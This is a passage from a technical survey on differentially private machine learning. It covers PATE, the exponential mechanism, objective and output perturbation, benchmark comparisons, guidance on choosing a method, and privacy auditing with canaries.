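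On MNIST the threshold was 200 votes out of 250, with noise of standard deviation 150 for the check and 40 for the label. An example with 240 votes for one label passes about 61% of the time, and one with 130 votes about 32%. The filter is weak, but in the worst case a check adds only 1/28 as much Rényi privacy loss as a label. The filter also tends to discard the examples that would add the most privacy loss under the data-dependent accounting and are most likely to get a wrong label.

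| Task | Method | Labels | ε | Student accuracy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Gaussian with threshold | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Gaussian with threshold | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | Laplace | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Gaussian with threshold | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
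| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Gaussian with threshold | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Glyph is the hardest of these tasks, with 150 kinds of printed character and wrong labels on at least 10% of the images. It needed 5,000 teachers and 65 million private images. All the values of ε depend on how much the teachers agree. Adding noise so that these values can be published would raise them by less than half.

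Switching from Laplace to Gaussian noise probably explains less of the improvement than Papernot and colleagues suggest. When the top label leads by four times the noise scale, they put the chance of a wrong label at about 2% with Laplace noise and 10⁻⁷ with Gaussian noise, but their formula gives 0.2% for Gaussian noise with two labels. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) reran the noisy vote on the original MNIST and SVHN counts. At equal privacy, Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and mixtures of the two shapes labelled examples about equally well. (In DP-SGD, by contrast, Gaussian noise did as well as or better than anything closer to Laplace.) Their test covered ten labels, so Gaussian noise may still help with 150, where more wrong labels have a chance to win.

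Studies conflict on how well PATE works for generating synthetic data. Some methods apply it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce realistic examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) cites a comparison in which PATE often gave a better trade-off than DP-SGD when the data could be split effectively. *How to DP-fy Your Data* cites a 2023 study in which privately trained GANs did significantly better than PATE versions. Splitting the data does more harm on small or complex datasets, so neither result shows which method will work better on a new dataset.

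### Votes on generated text

The same language model can serve as every teacher, with a different set of private records in each prompt, so no teacher needs to be trained. But text rarely has one right continuation. If 1,000 teachers choose independently among 100 equally good next words, each word gets about ten votes and the noise determines which word wins.

*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the teachers agree more often without changing any teacher's token probabilities. At each step, it draws a random number uⱼ from an exponential distribution for every possible token j and uses the same numbers for all the teachers. A teacher that gives token j probability pⱼ votes for the token with the highest pⱼ/uⱼ. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the draws are 1.2 and 0.3. The ratios are 0.5 and 1.33, so every teacher with those probabilities votes for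 the second token. Over many draws, each of these teachers still votes for the first token 60% of the time.

A record still affects only one vote, so the usual noise protects it. A token with a low probability can now win by a wide margin if many teachers give it some probability, but a patient's name that appears in only one teacher's prompt cannot. Cohen and colleagues report that the privacy loss needed to reach a given output quality fell by orders of magnitude on tasks such as generating synthetic records.

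### The exponential mechanism

PATE selects a label by adding noise to its votes. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar's exponential mechanism, from 2007, selects from any list of candidates that a developer can score. Let u(D, y) be the score of candidate y on dataset D, and let Δ be the most that one record can change any score. The mechanism chooses y with probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(D, y) / (2Δ)).

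The exponential mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy. The probability of choosing y is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Moving to a neighbouring dataset changes each score by at most Δ, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) · e^(ε/2) = e^ε.

Some texts, including the survey by Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, leave 2Δ out of the exponential mechanism's formula and give the guarantee as 2εΔ. Code that uses their weights but reports ε therefore understates the privacy parameter by a factor of two when Δ = 1.

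Suppose five models make 100, 110, 130, 150 and 300 mistakes on private validation records. Replacing a record changes each total by at most 1, so the exponential mechanism gives a model with z mistakes the weight e^(−εz/2). The table gives the result for ε = 0.1, with the best model's weight set to 1.

| Mistakes | Relative weight | Probability of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 52.3% |
| 110 | 0.607 | 31.7% |
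| 130 | 0.223 | 11.7% |
| 150 | 0.082 | 4.3% |
| 300 | 0.00005 | 0.002% |

The mechanism often fails to pick the best model but almost never picks the terrible one. On average, the chosen model makes about nine more mistakes than the best. At ε = 1, however, the mechanism picks the best model 99.3% of the time.

A general limit follows from the weights. A model with at least t more mistakes than the best has a probability of at most e^(−εt/2), so m candidates together have at most a probability of m · e^(−εt/2) of producing such a choice. With probability 1 − β, the selected model therefore makes at most

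2 · ln(m/β) / ε

more mistakes than the best. For five models, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is 92. The actual figures are better: the first three models win 95.7% of the time, and they are at most 30 mistakes behind.

If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, the developer can drop the factor of 2 from the exponential mechanism's exponent. A new record can only add mistakes, so all the weights move in the same direction and the changes partly cancel when the weights are normalised into probabilities. Dropping the factor raises the best model's probability of being chosen from 52% to 70%.

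### Private tuning on separate data

The exponential mechanism's privacy proof covers only the choice among the candidates. If training them also used private data, that training needs its own guarantee. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri et al., 2011) combines private training with private selection. To compare m penalty strengths, the procedure splits the data into m + 1 equal parts, trains one private model on each of the first m, and counts each model's mistakes on the last. The exponential mechanism then uses these counts to pick the model to release.

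Each record affects either one model's training or the final choice, so the whole procedure satisfies the same ε as a single training run. The list of penalties must not depend on the private data. The limit on extra mistakes grows slowly with the number of candidates, but adding candidates leaves less data to train each one. With 45,000 records and five penalties, each model trains on 7,500 records, and output perturbation at a given penalty needs six times as much noise as it would if the model trained on all 45,000.

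A developer could instead retrain on all the data with the selected penalty, for a total privacy loss of 2ε. However, the best penalty for 7,500 records is probably too strong for 45,000. With random search, described earlier for DP-SGD, every run can use all the data, but the search adds more privacy loss.

### Choosing the parameters themselves

The exponential mechanism can also choose among all models of a given type. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues used it in 2008 to prove that any finite class of classifiers that can be learned from a reasonable number of examples can also be learned privately. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

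A rule over 100 yes-or-no features can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible rules. At ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism selects a rule that, with 95% probability, makes at most 2,257 more mistakes than the best one, or about 0.2% of a million records. But a direct implementation would have to score every rule, so Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the method as general but computationally inefficient. The result also does not extend to every infinite class of rules. For example, a single cut-off on the real line is easy to learn without privacy, but no private method can learn it for arbitrary data.

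For models with continuous parameters, the mechanism draws θ from a region fixed in advance, with density proportional to

exp(−ε · [total loss] / (2R)),

where R is the widest range that one record's loss can cover within the region. This is closely related to Bayesian statistics. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and all parameters in the region are equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−[total loss]). A single draw from it therefore already satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2R. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1 and weights of length at most 5, R is 5 and ε is 10. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 before sampling lowers ε to 1. Each further draw costs the same again.

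Bassily and colleagues proved in 2014 that this method is nearly optimal for convex Lipschitz losses under pure differential privacy. Its average excess risk is at most 2Rp/(εn) for p parameters and n records. In the earlier census example at ε = 0.1, with weights of length up to 11.8, this bound is 0.55. A model with all weights at zero has a loss of only 0.69, so the bound is too loose to be of much use here. Allowing a small δ improves the dependence on the number of parameters from p to √p.

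Gopi, Lee and Liu (2022) showed that the exponential mechanism can achieve this better rate too, if the developer adds a penalty. They draw θ with density proportional to exp(−k · F(θ)), where F is the total loss plus (nΛ/2)‖θ‖². For gradients of length at most 1 and neighbours that replace one record, the result satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with

μ = 2 · √(k / (nΛ)).

For the census data with Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this allows a k of about 0.087. The draw then raises the expected average penalised loss by at most 0.027.

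Sampling adds less noise than output perturbation but more than objective perturbation. For a quadratic loss, in a direction where the total curvature is ten times the penalty's, sampling moves the parameters roughly a third as far as output perturbation with Gaussian noise at about the same privacy guarantee, and objective perturbation moves them a tenth as far. Unlike the tight guarantee for objective perturbation, the sampling result covers any convex Lipschitz loss.

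### Why an approximate sample can leak

Computers can rarely draw exactly from these densities. The usual substitute is a Markov chain, which moves θ in many small random steps until the distribution of θ is close to the target. The privacy proof assumes an exact draw from the target, so it does not by itself cover the chain's approximate output.

In the earlier example, the loss has two almost equally deep valleys, and one record determines which is lower. An exact sampler would choose each valley about half the time on either dataset, so its output would reveal little about the record. If the chain starts from the ordinary trained solution and never crosses between the valleys, its output reveals the record almost with certainty. The samples would look reasonable in both cases.

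If the chain's distribution differs from the target by at most η in the probability of any event, the output satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

δ = (1 + e^ε) · η.

At ε = 1, an error of η = 1%, which would be harmless in most statistical work, gives δ = 0.037. Because δ is above zero, the guarantee is also no longer pure. Reaching δ = 10⁻⁶ requires η below 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, far smaller than the usual convergence checks can detect, so the developer needs a theorem that bounds η after a fixed number of steps. Gopi, Lee and Liu provide one for their density, and the number of loss evaluations grows only with the square of ln(p/η).

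Langevin dynamics offers a way around the problem. Each step moves θ down the gradient and adds Gaussian noise:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η′∇F(θₜ) + √(2η′/k) · zₜ,

where η′ is the step size and each coordinate of zₜ is a standard normal draw. This is noisy gradient descent on the full dataset. If the gradients have a known limit, an accountant can compute a guarantee for the steps the code actually takes, whether or not the chain has converged. The accountant's total keeps growing with the number of steps, but Altschuler and Talwar proved in 2022 that the true privacy loss levels off for smooth convex losses on a bounded region, provided that the developer releases only the final parameters.

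Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023) restored pure differential privacy (δ = 0) by adding a little noise to the Markov chain's output, in proportion to a proven limit on the output's distance from an exact sample. Approximate Minima Perturbation covers a solver's error in the same way. Both methods fail if the stated limit on the error is wrong.

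## Comparing the methods and choosing one

The methods differ most in which models they can train and in what their privacy proofs require. In this table, "approximate" means a guarantee with δ above zero.

| Method | Suitable models | Guarantee | What the proof requires | Running time | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Any with per-example gradients | Approximate | Correct clipping and sampling; training may stop at any step | Batch size × steps | Learning rate, batch size, steps, clipping threshold |
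| Output perturbation | Convex, Lipschitz losses | Either | A proven limit on how far one record moves the result | One ordinary training run | Penalty, or passes and learning rate |
| Objective perturbation | Generalised linear models with smooth, Lipschitz losses | Either | The exact minimum, or extra output noise, or enough steps of plain gradient descent | One ordinary training run | Penalty and noise, for which rules exist that ignore the data |
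| Noisy counts and sums | Naive Bayes, linear regression | Either | Nothing once the noise is in | One pass | Any penalty, with no further privacy loss |
| PATE | Classifiers, given unlabelled public examples | Either | Each record reaches only one teacher | One run per teacher, plus the student | Teachers, vote noise, threshold |
| Exponential mechanism on a list | Any candidates whose scores have known sensitivity | Pure | An exact draw, which is easy here | One score per candidate | None |
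| Exponential mechanism on continuous parameters | Convex, Lipschitz losses | Either | An exact draw, or a proven limit on its error | Often slow | Allowed region or penalty |

### The best accuracy a private method can reach

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) proves lower bounds on the excess risk of private convex learners. Let n be the number of records, p the number of parameters, G the maximum length of a single record's gradient, and W the largest distance between two allowed parameter vectors. For G = W = 1, no private method can guarantee an excess risk below the values in this table, ignoring constant factors. The numbers are for n = 100,000, p = 100 and ε = 1.

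| Loss | Pure | Approximate, with δ well below 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | p/(εn) = 10⁻³ | √p/(εn) = 10⁻⁴ |
| Strongly convex | p²/(ε²n²) = 10⁻⁶ | p/(ε²n²) = 10⁻⁸ |

For convex losses, other values of G and W multiply the limit by GW.

In the proof, each record d is a list of p entries, each either 1/√p or −1/√p, and the loss is −θ · d, where θ has length at most 1. The best θ points in the same direction as the sum of the records. A private learner that found this direction accurately would also give accurate private answers to p averages at once, which earlier theorems rule out. In the hardest case here, the 100,000 records almost cancel, leaving a sum about 10 units long. A private method cannot reliably find the direction of this sum, and missing it raises the average loss by about 10/100,000 = 10⁻⁴.

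Apart from logarithmic factors, DP-SGD reaches both limits for approximate privacy, and objective perturbation reaches the convex one if the loss is smooth enough. For pure privacy, the exponential mechanism reaches the convex limit. For strongly convex losses, Bassily and colleagues use half of ε for output perturbation, which finds a small region that almost certainly contains the minimum, and the other half for the exponential mechanism within that region. If the loss has a curvature of 1, this lowers the risk in the example from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, ignoring a factor of ln n.

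For support vector machines, smoothing the loss before objective perturbation can leave an excess risk √n times the limit, or 316 times in this example.

These rates are better for ranking methods than for predicting accuracy. The 2014 guarantee for DP-SGD includes logarithmic factors that multiply to about 470 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which turns 10⁻⁴ into 0.047 before any constants. A direct calculation for logistic regression is more useful. If inputs have length at most 1 and the best weights have length R, objective perturbation has an average excess loss of at most

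p·s²/(2Λn²) + ΛR²/2,

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and Λ is the penalty strength. The two terms measure the harm from the noise and from the penalty. Setting Λ = s√p/(nR) minimises the total, which is then s√p·R/n. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, s is about 4.5, so R = 5 gives a limit of 0.0023 with Λ = 0.00009. The pure version gives 0.010, although a factor of two comes from its stricter definition of neighbouring datasets. The developer has to guess R without using the private data.

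The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need to reach the convex limit. The 2014 version of DP-SGD takes ten billion steps. *Private Non-smooth ERM and SCO in Subquadratic Steps* (Kulkarni, Lee and Liu, 2021) reduced this to about n^1.5/p^(1/8) + n²/p gradient computations, or 120 million here, ignoring constants and logarithms. Objective perturbation needs about 1.2 million for smooth generalised linear models.

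### Two benchmarks with opposite results

Iyengar and colleagues compared the methods on 13 datasets, including four from Uber. They tried many settings for each method and kept those with the best average test accuracy over ten runs, without counting the privacy loss from this search in ε. They set δ = 1/n². The table gives some of their results for logistic regression at ε = 0.1, in percent. "Objective" is Approximate Minima Perturbation, and "output" is the convex version of Wu and colleagues' method.

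| Dataset | Training records | Features | √p/(εn) | No privacy | Output | Objective | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, dataset 2 | 14.4 million | 294 | 0.00001 | 72.2 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| KDDCup99 | 56,000 | 114 | 0.002 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Adult | 36,000 | 104 | 0.003 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| Real-sim | 58,000 | 20,958 | 0.025 | 93.3 | 66.1 | 73.1 | 66.3 |
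| RCV1 | 40,000 | 47,236 | 0.054 | 93.5 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 55.1 |

Objective perturbation was best, or tied for best, on ten of the 13 datasets. Its lead was largest on datasets with many features relative to the number of records. On the Uber datasets, which have 4 to 19 million records, the three private methods were within a point of one another, so the choice of method matters little when √p/(εn) is tiny.

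Iyengar and colleagues also tested a version of objective perturbation whose settings came from synthetic data, so it needed no private tuning. It scored 78.7% on Adult, only 0.4 points below the tuned version, but on RCV1 it was 4.3 points below.

*Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite ranking on four of the same datasets. Its ε was 1 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other datasets, and also didn't include the privacy loss from tuning.

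| Method | Adult | MNIST | Real-sim | RCV1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, Iyengar and colleagues | 78.5 | 68.6 | 66.3 | 55.1 |
| DP-SGD, Yu and colleagues | 80.4 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| Noisy gradient descent on the full dataset | 80.9 | 88.6 | 76.1 | 74.9 |
| Objective perturbation | 79.3 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 |
| Output perturbation | 77.4 | 69.4 | 73.2 | 66.7 |

The score for objective perturbation hardly changed between the two studies, while DP-SGD improved by 2 to 19 points. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to two changes. They computed the privacy loss numerically, which let them add less noise than the loose general formula Iyengar and colleagues had used, and they halved the learning rate midway through training.

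The MNIST result has another cause. Objective and output perturbation had to train ten yes-or-no classifiers, one for each digit, and split the privacy budget ε among them. Yu and colleagues trained one ten-class model with DP-SGD and gave it the whole budget. This is an advantage of DP-SGD for problems with several classes, but it is only weak evidence about how the methods compare on yes-or-no prediction.

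The two studies also limited gradients differently. Iyengar and colleagues shortened long input vectors before training. Yu and colleagues clipped the gradients to a maximum length of 1, or 0.5 on Real-sim and RCV1. In logistic regression, the gradient is the input multiplied by the prediction error. An input of length 2 with an error of 0.2 has a gradient of length 0.4, so clipping at 0.5 doesn't change it. Shortening the input to length 1 would reduce that record's influence throughout training, even when the model predicts it well.

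Yu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for their result. Earlier accuracy bounds for noisy gradient descent depended on the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction, but they proved one that depends roughly on the average curvature. For linear regression on a set of Boston house prices, the smallest curvature is 0.0034 and the average is 0.34, so the bound for DP-SGD falls by a factor of about 100. They argue that the other methods cannot benefit because those methods add no noise during training. But the penalty in objective perturbation also limits how far noise can move the parameters in a flat direction, so the theorem does not prove that DP-SGD must be more accurate.

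### Charging DP-SGD for its tuning

Redberg and colleagues tested how counting tuning against the privacy budget affects accuracy. They first tried ten learning rates for DP-SGD without counting the search toward ε. They then repeated the comparison using Papernot and Steinke's method, which makes a random number of training runs, so that the search and the final model together met the stated ε. For objective perturbation, they could try different solver settings without using any of the budget, and they set the penalty and noise by a fixed rule. The table gives accuracy in percent at δ = 10⁻⁵.

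| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD, free tuning | Objective perturbation | DP-SGD, charged tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.61 | 81.37 | 78.32 |
| Adult | 1 | 83.54 | 83.18 | 82.40 |
| Adult | 8 | 84.19 | 83.99 | 83.66 |
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 93.85 | 90.05 | 77.34 |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 95.25 | 94.50 | 93.15 |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.43 | 95.30 | 95.17 |

DP-SGD is always slightly ahead when hyperparameter tuning isn't counted toward the privacy budget. When it is counted, objective perturbation is ahead at every ε, by 3 points on Adult and 13 on Synthetic-L at ε = 0.1, but by less than half a point at ε = 8. The extra noise does more harm on Synthetic-L because it has only 10,000 records.

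These scores are not directly comparable with those of Iyengar and colleagues. At ε = 0.1, objective perturbation scored 81.37% on Adult in the study by Redberg and colleagues and 79.1% in the earlier study. They used a tighter privacy analysis than the earlier study, but also a much larger δ and the less demanding add-or-remove definition of neighbours.

The comparison could still be unfair to DP-SGD. Redberg and colleagues fixed its batch size at 256 and its training at 60 passes, and they note that the best accounting methods for DP-SGD did not yet work with private tuning. Full-batch DP-SGD might also avoid the need for tuning. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1 and a negligible penalty, the learning rate can in theory be set as high as 4 without looking at the data. None of these studies tested this.

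### Broader and more recent comparisons

*DP-UTIL* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) compared adding noise to the inputs, the objective, the gradients, the parameters and the predictions. With logistic regression on COVID-19 patient records at ε = 1, the model lost 14.5% of its non-private accuracy with objective perturbation, 12.9% with DP-SGD and 20.1% with output perturbation. On loan data, the losses with objective perturbation and DP-SGD were almost equal, at 36.8% and 36%. The objective perturbation code followed the 2011 method, which gives pure differential privacy, so it met a stricter guarantee than DP-SGD.

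Jarin and Eshete found that adding noise to predictions with PATE barely reduced accuracy at ε = 1. But that ε sets the noise for the vote on a single prediction. With Laplace noise of scale 1, each prediction has a privacy parameter of 2, so basic composition gives a total of 2,000 for a thousand predictions.

Output perturbation did poorly partly because its penalty was fixed at 0.0001. With 25,000 training records, the sensitivity is 0.8, and the classical Gaussian formula at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires noise with a standard deviation of 3.9 on every weight. A stronger penalty would have reduced that noise.

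*Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms* (2026) compares output and objective perturbation for linear regression with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Output perturbation gave better privacy at slightly lower accuracy, while objective perturbation needed more careful tuning of the noise. The study measures privacy by an average statistical distance, so its ranking may not hold under the worst-case guarantee of differential privacy.

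*Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (Cortild and Cartis, 2026) adds a random quadratic term to the loss instead of a linear one, so gradients no longer need to be bounded everywhere. This could help with squared-error loss. The paper compares the method with ordinary objective perturbation, so how it ranks against a well-tuned DP-SGD is still unclear.

### For a deep network

DP-SGD is the better choice in most cases because clipping limits each record's influence whatever the shape of the loss, while output and objective perturbation require a loss whose minimum moves little when one record changes. Where random sampling is impractical, as it is on phones, correlated noise is the better choice.

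*Oracle Efficient Private Nonconvex Optimization* (Neel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) extends objective perturbation to some non-convex problems by using solvers that can prove when they have found the lowest loss. Such solvers exist for integer programming, but ordinary neural-network training provides no such proof.

Training only the last layer of a public pretrained network is worth trying before training the whole network privately. Training the last layer is a convex problem, so the advice for logistic regression applies. PATE is worth testing for classification if there are unlabelled public examples and enough private records to train many teachers, though the evidence comparing it with DP-SGD is thin and conflicting.

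### For logistic regression on a modest table of records

Approximate Minima Perturbation, with the fixed settings of Redberg and colleagues, is a good first choice for a dataset with tens of thousands of records, about 100 features and two classes when there is no public data for tuning. This avoids using any of the privacy budget for tuning, which matters most when ε is 1 or less. The evidence is limited, because the detailed results that count tuning toward the privacy budget cover two datasets, one of them synthetic, and come from researchers who were improving objective perturbation.

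If similar public data can supply the learning rate and number of steps, the best choice is noisy gradient descent on the full dataset, which gave the best results in Yu and colleagues' tests. Gradient methods are also better for several classes, because one model can use the whole privacy budget. With millions of records and a few hundred features, the methods differ little in accuracy, so it makes sense to choose the one that is easiest to implement and check.

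An analyst who needs only one coefficient, such as a treatment effect, may not need to release a whole model. *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter* (2025) develops a form of output perturbation for this case and tests it on simulated and US census data.

### When δ must be zero

The first step is to check whether pure privacy is really required. Gaussian noise does not fail catastrophically, and allowing a small δ makes the best possible excess risk ten times lower in the example with 100 parameters.

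If pure privacy is necessary, Laplace noise suits models built from a few counts. For logistic regression, the original 2011 version of objective perturbation is a good choice, since it was more accurate than output perturbation in its developers' tests. If noise is added to cover the solver's error, that noise must also give pure privacy. For convex losses with corners, the exponential mechanism has the best guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the draw is exact or the sampler's error has a suitable proven limit.

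Standard DP-SGD cannot provide pure differential privacy (δ = 0) because it uses Gaussian noise. For fine-tuning a large network, the zeroth-order method with Laplace noise can provide it, and so can PATE if the number of labels is small. There is little evidence on accuracy at δ = 0, since the main benchmarks above used a positive δ.

### For a choice among a few finished models

The exponential mechanism is well suited to choosing among trained models, with each model scored by its number of mistakes on private records not used in training. If the models have their own privacy guarantees or were trained without private data, only the choice needs protection. Adding noise to their parameters would make the models worse without making the choice private. With ten models and ε = 1, the selected model makes at most 11 more mistakes than the best one, with 95% probability. That is a loss of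 about 1 percentage point in accuracy on 1,000 validation records, or 0.1 on 10,000.

Models should be compared by their number of mistakes rather than their average log loss, because one confident wrong prediction can change log loss without limit. If the validation records are public, the developer can choose the model that performs best on them. If the models came from repeated private runs and the developer will release only the winner, Papernot and Steinke's random-stopping method can give a lower total privacy loss than adding up the losses from all the runs.

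## Testing whether a private training run leaks more than it claims

A privacy accountant computes an upper bound on how much a training run can leak if the code does what the proof assumes. In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks the training procedure and uses the attack's success to calculate a lower bound on the leakage. If this lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, the proof or the code is wrong. If it is lower, the true ε may also be lower than claimed, or the attack may be weak.

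### From error rates to a bound on ε

The auditor trains many models on a dataset D and many more on D plus one extra record, called a canary. An attack then guesses which dataset produced each model. Rearranging the earlier limits on an attacker's errors gives

ε ≥ ln[(1 − δ − P_FN) / P_FP]  and  ε ≥ ln[(1 − δ − P_FP) / P_FN],

and the auditor uses the larger value.

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack reported the target record as present in 17 of the 1,000 models trained with it (1.7%) and 2 of the 1,000 trained without it (0.2%). The ratio of these rates, 8.5, suggests ε ≥ 2.1, but two false alarms are too few to estimate the false-positive rate well. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, allows a false-positive rate as high as 0.72% and a detection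 rate as low as 0.99%. At those limits the ratio is only 1.38, which gives ε ≥ 0.32, close to the 0.31 in the paper.

Even a perfect attack on these 2,000 models would give a lower bound on ε of only 5.60, so an audit of this size cannot disprove a claim of ε = 8. Disproving it would take a perfect attack on about 11,000 models of each kind.

### Six attackers and the gaps they leave

Nasr and colleagues repeated the experiment with increasingly powerful attackers. The table gives one result for each, and the claimed ε differs between rows.

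| What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | Lower bound found |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the final model | Nothing; the canary is an ordinary record | 0.31 for ε = 4 |
| The final model | One specially designed record | About a tenth of the claimed ε |
| Every intermediate model | One specially designed record | 0.25 for ε = 2 |
| Every intermediate model | A new designed record at each step | 0.37 for ε = 2 |
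| Every intermediate model | One gradient, planted directly | 0.3 for ε = 1 |
| Every intermediate model | The planted gradient and the whole dataset | 3.6 for ε = 4 |

To design a record, the attacker trains similar models and alters an input until they predict it badly. Training on that input then changes the model noticeably. The attacker who plants a gradient gives it the maximum permitted length, concentrates it in a few parameters that otherwise barely move, and looks for that pattern in the updates. The last attacker also chooses records that the starting model already labels perfectly and sets the learning rate to zero, so the other records add almost nothing to the updates. The guarantee has to hold for any dataset and learning rate, including ones no real developer would use.

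The accountant's figure is therefore nearly exact for the attacker it assumes. Attackers gained little from seeing the intermediate models alone, and more from controlling gradients and data. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) obtained nearly exact bounds on ordinary datasets too, for an attacker who sees every update. Because they knew the noise was Gaussian, they could estimate how likely rare outcomes were from common ones, so they needed two training runs instead of thousands.

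### Auditing a single run

Large models are too expensive to train even twice for an audit. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) use many canaries in a single run and flip a separate coin to decide whether each one enters the training data. After training, the auditor scores the canaries, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

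With δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to be large than if each guess were independently correct with that maximum probability. For example, if 90 of 100 guesses are right, the 95% lower limit on the success probability is 83.6%, so ε is at least 1.6. If all 100 were right, the lower bound on ε would be 3.5. In a test on CIFAR-10, they found ε ≥ 1.8 for a model with a proven ε of 4, using an attacker who saw every update. Another design groups the canaries into sets of K, trains on one from each set and has the auditor guess which one was used. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes this design as giving better estimates.

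Turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess discards information, so in *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the scores themselves. At each step they measure how far the noisy update points in a canary's direction, and they sum these measurements over the run. The totals for included and excluded canaries form two bell curves, whose centres are about 1.6 noise standard deviations apart with their settings. They fit both curves and compute ε from the least revealing pair consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

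On CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8, this method gave a lower bound of 6.65 on ε. Steinke and colleagues' method gave 3.33, and a sharper one by Mahloujifar and colleagues gave 4.70. Agrawal and colleagues then introduced three faults into the code while still claiming ε = 8. An audit detects a fault only if its lower bound exceeds 8.

| Fault | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
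|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the actual clipping threshold | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as the accountant assumed | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the sampling rate the accountant assumed | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The older method missed all three faults, even the one that raised ε to almost 22. The stronger bounds depend on the scores following bell curves, an assumption the older methods don't make. The scores fit bell curves closely in this experiment.

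These methods require the auditor to plant canaries before training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a way to audit a model after its release, by comparing records known to be in the training data with records known to be outside it. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as their dates. The auditor has to correct for these differences, as in an observational medical study, and the reliability of the result depends on how well this is done.

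### When the attacker sees only the final model

Privacy accounting usually assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model, although most developers release only the last one. Hiding the intermediate models improves the guarantee for some loss functions but not for others.

With a linear loss, the gradients do not depend on the parameters. If a record enters only the first step of a 100-step run, the noise from all 100 steps masks its influence in the final model, and this noise is ten times as large as the noise from one step. If the record enters every step, its influence is 100 times as large, but the noise is the same. The ratio of influence to noise is then 10/σ, the same ratio an attacker would get from seeing all 100 updates.

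With a strongly convex loss, each step also moves the parameters towards the minimum, so the influence of earlier steps fades. If each step on a quadratic loss shrinks the remaining distance by 10%, the ratio stays below 4.4/σ however long training lasts. For an attacker who sees every update, it would reach 100/σ after 10,000 steps.

Feldman and colleagues proved in 2018 that hiding intermediate models improves the privacy guarantee for smooth convex losses during a single pass over the data. Later theorems cover many passes for smooth, strongly convex losses, and Altschuler and Talwar's result covers convex losses on a bounded region. A developer training logistic regression can use one of these analyses if its conditions hold and the intermediate models stay secret.

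No such theorem can hold for every non-convex loss, because *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs one for which it fails. With this loss, the parameters store a running total of the evidence about the target record, and at each step the gradient function adds the evidence from the latest update. The final model then reveals as much as all the intermediate models together. Nobody would train a useful model with this loss, so the result leaves open whether ordinary neural networks get some extra protection.

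Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) tested this in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* by planting gradients chosen before training. When they planted one at every step, with its full length in a single parameter, leakage from the final model alone reached the accountant's limit. When they planted gradients only at some steps, the result depended on the batch size. With batches large relative to the noise, an attacker who also designed the loss still reached the limit. With small batches, a gap remained, which they consider strong evidence that hiding the intermediate models helps, though less than it does for convex losses. Existing theorems for non-convex losses require the code to confine the parameters to a bounded region or shrink them strongly at each step.

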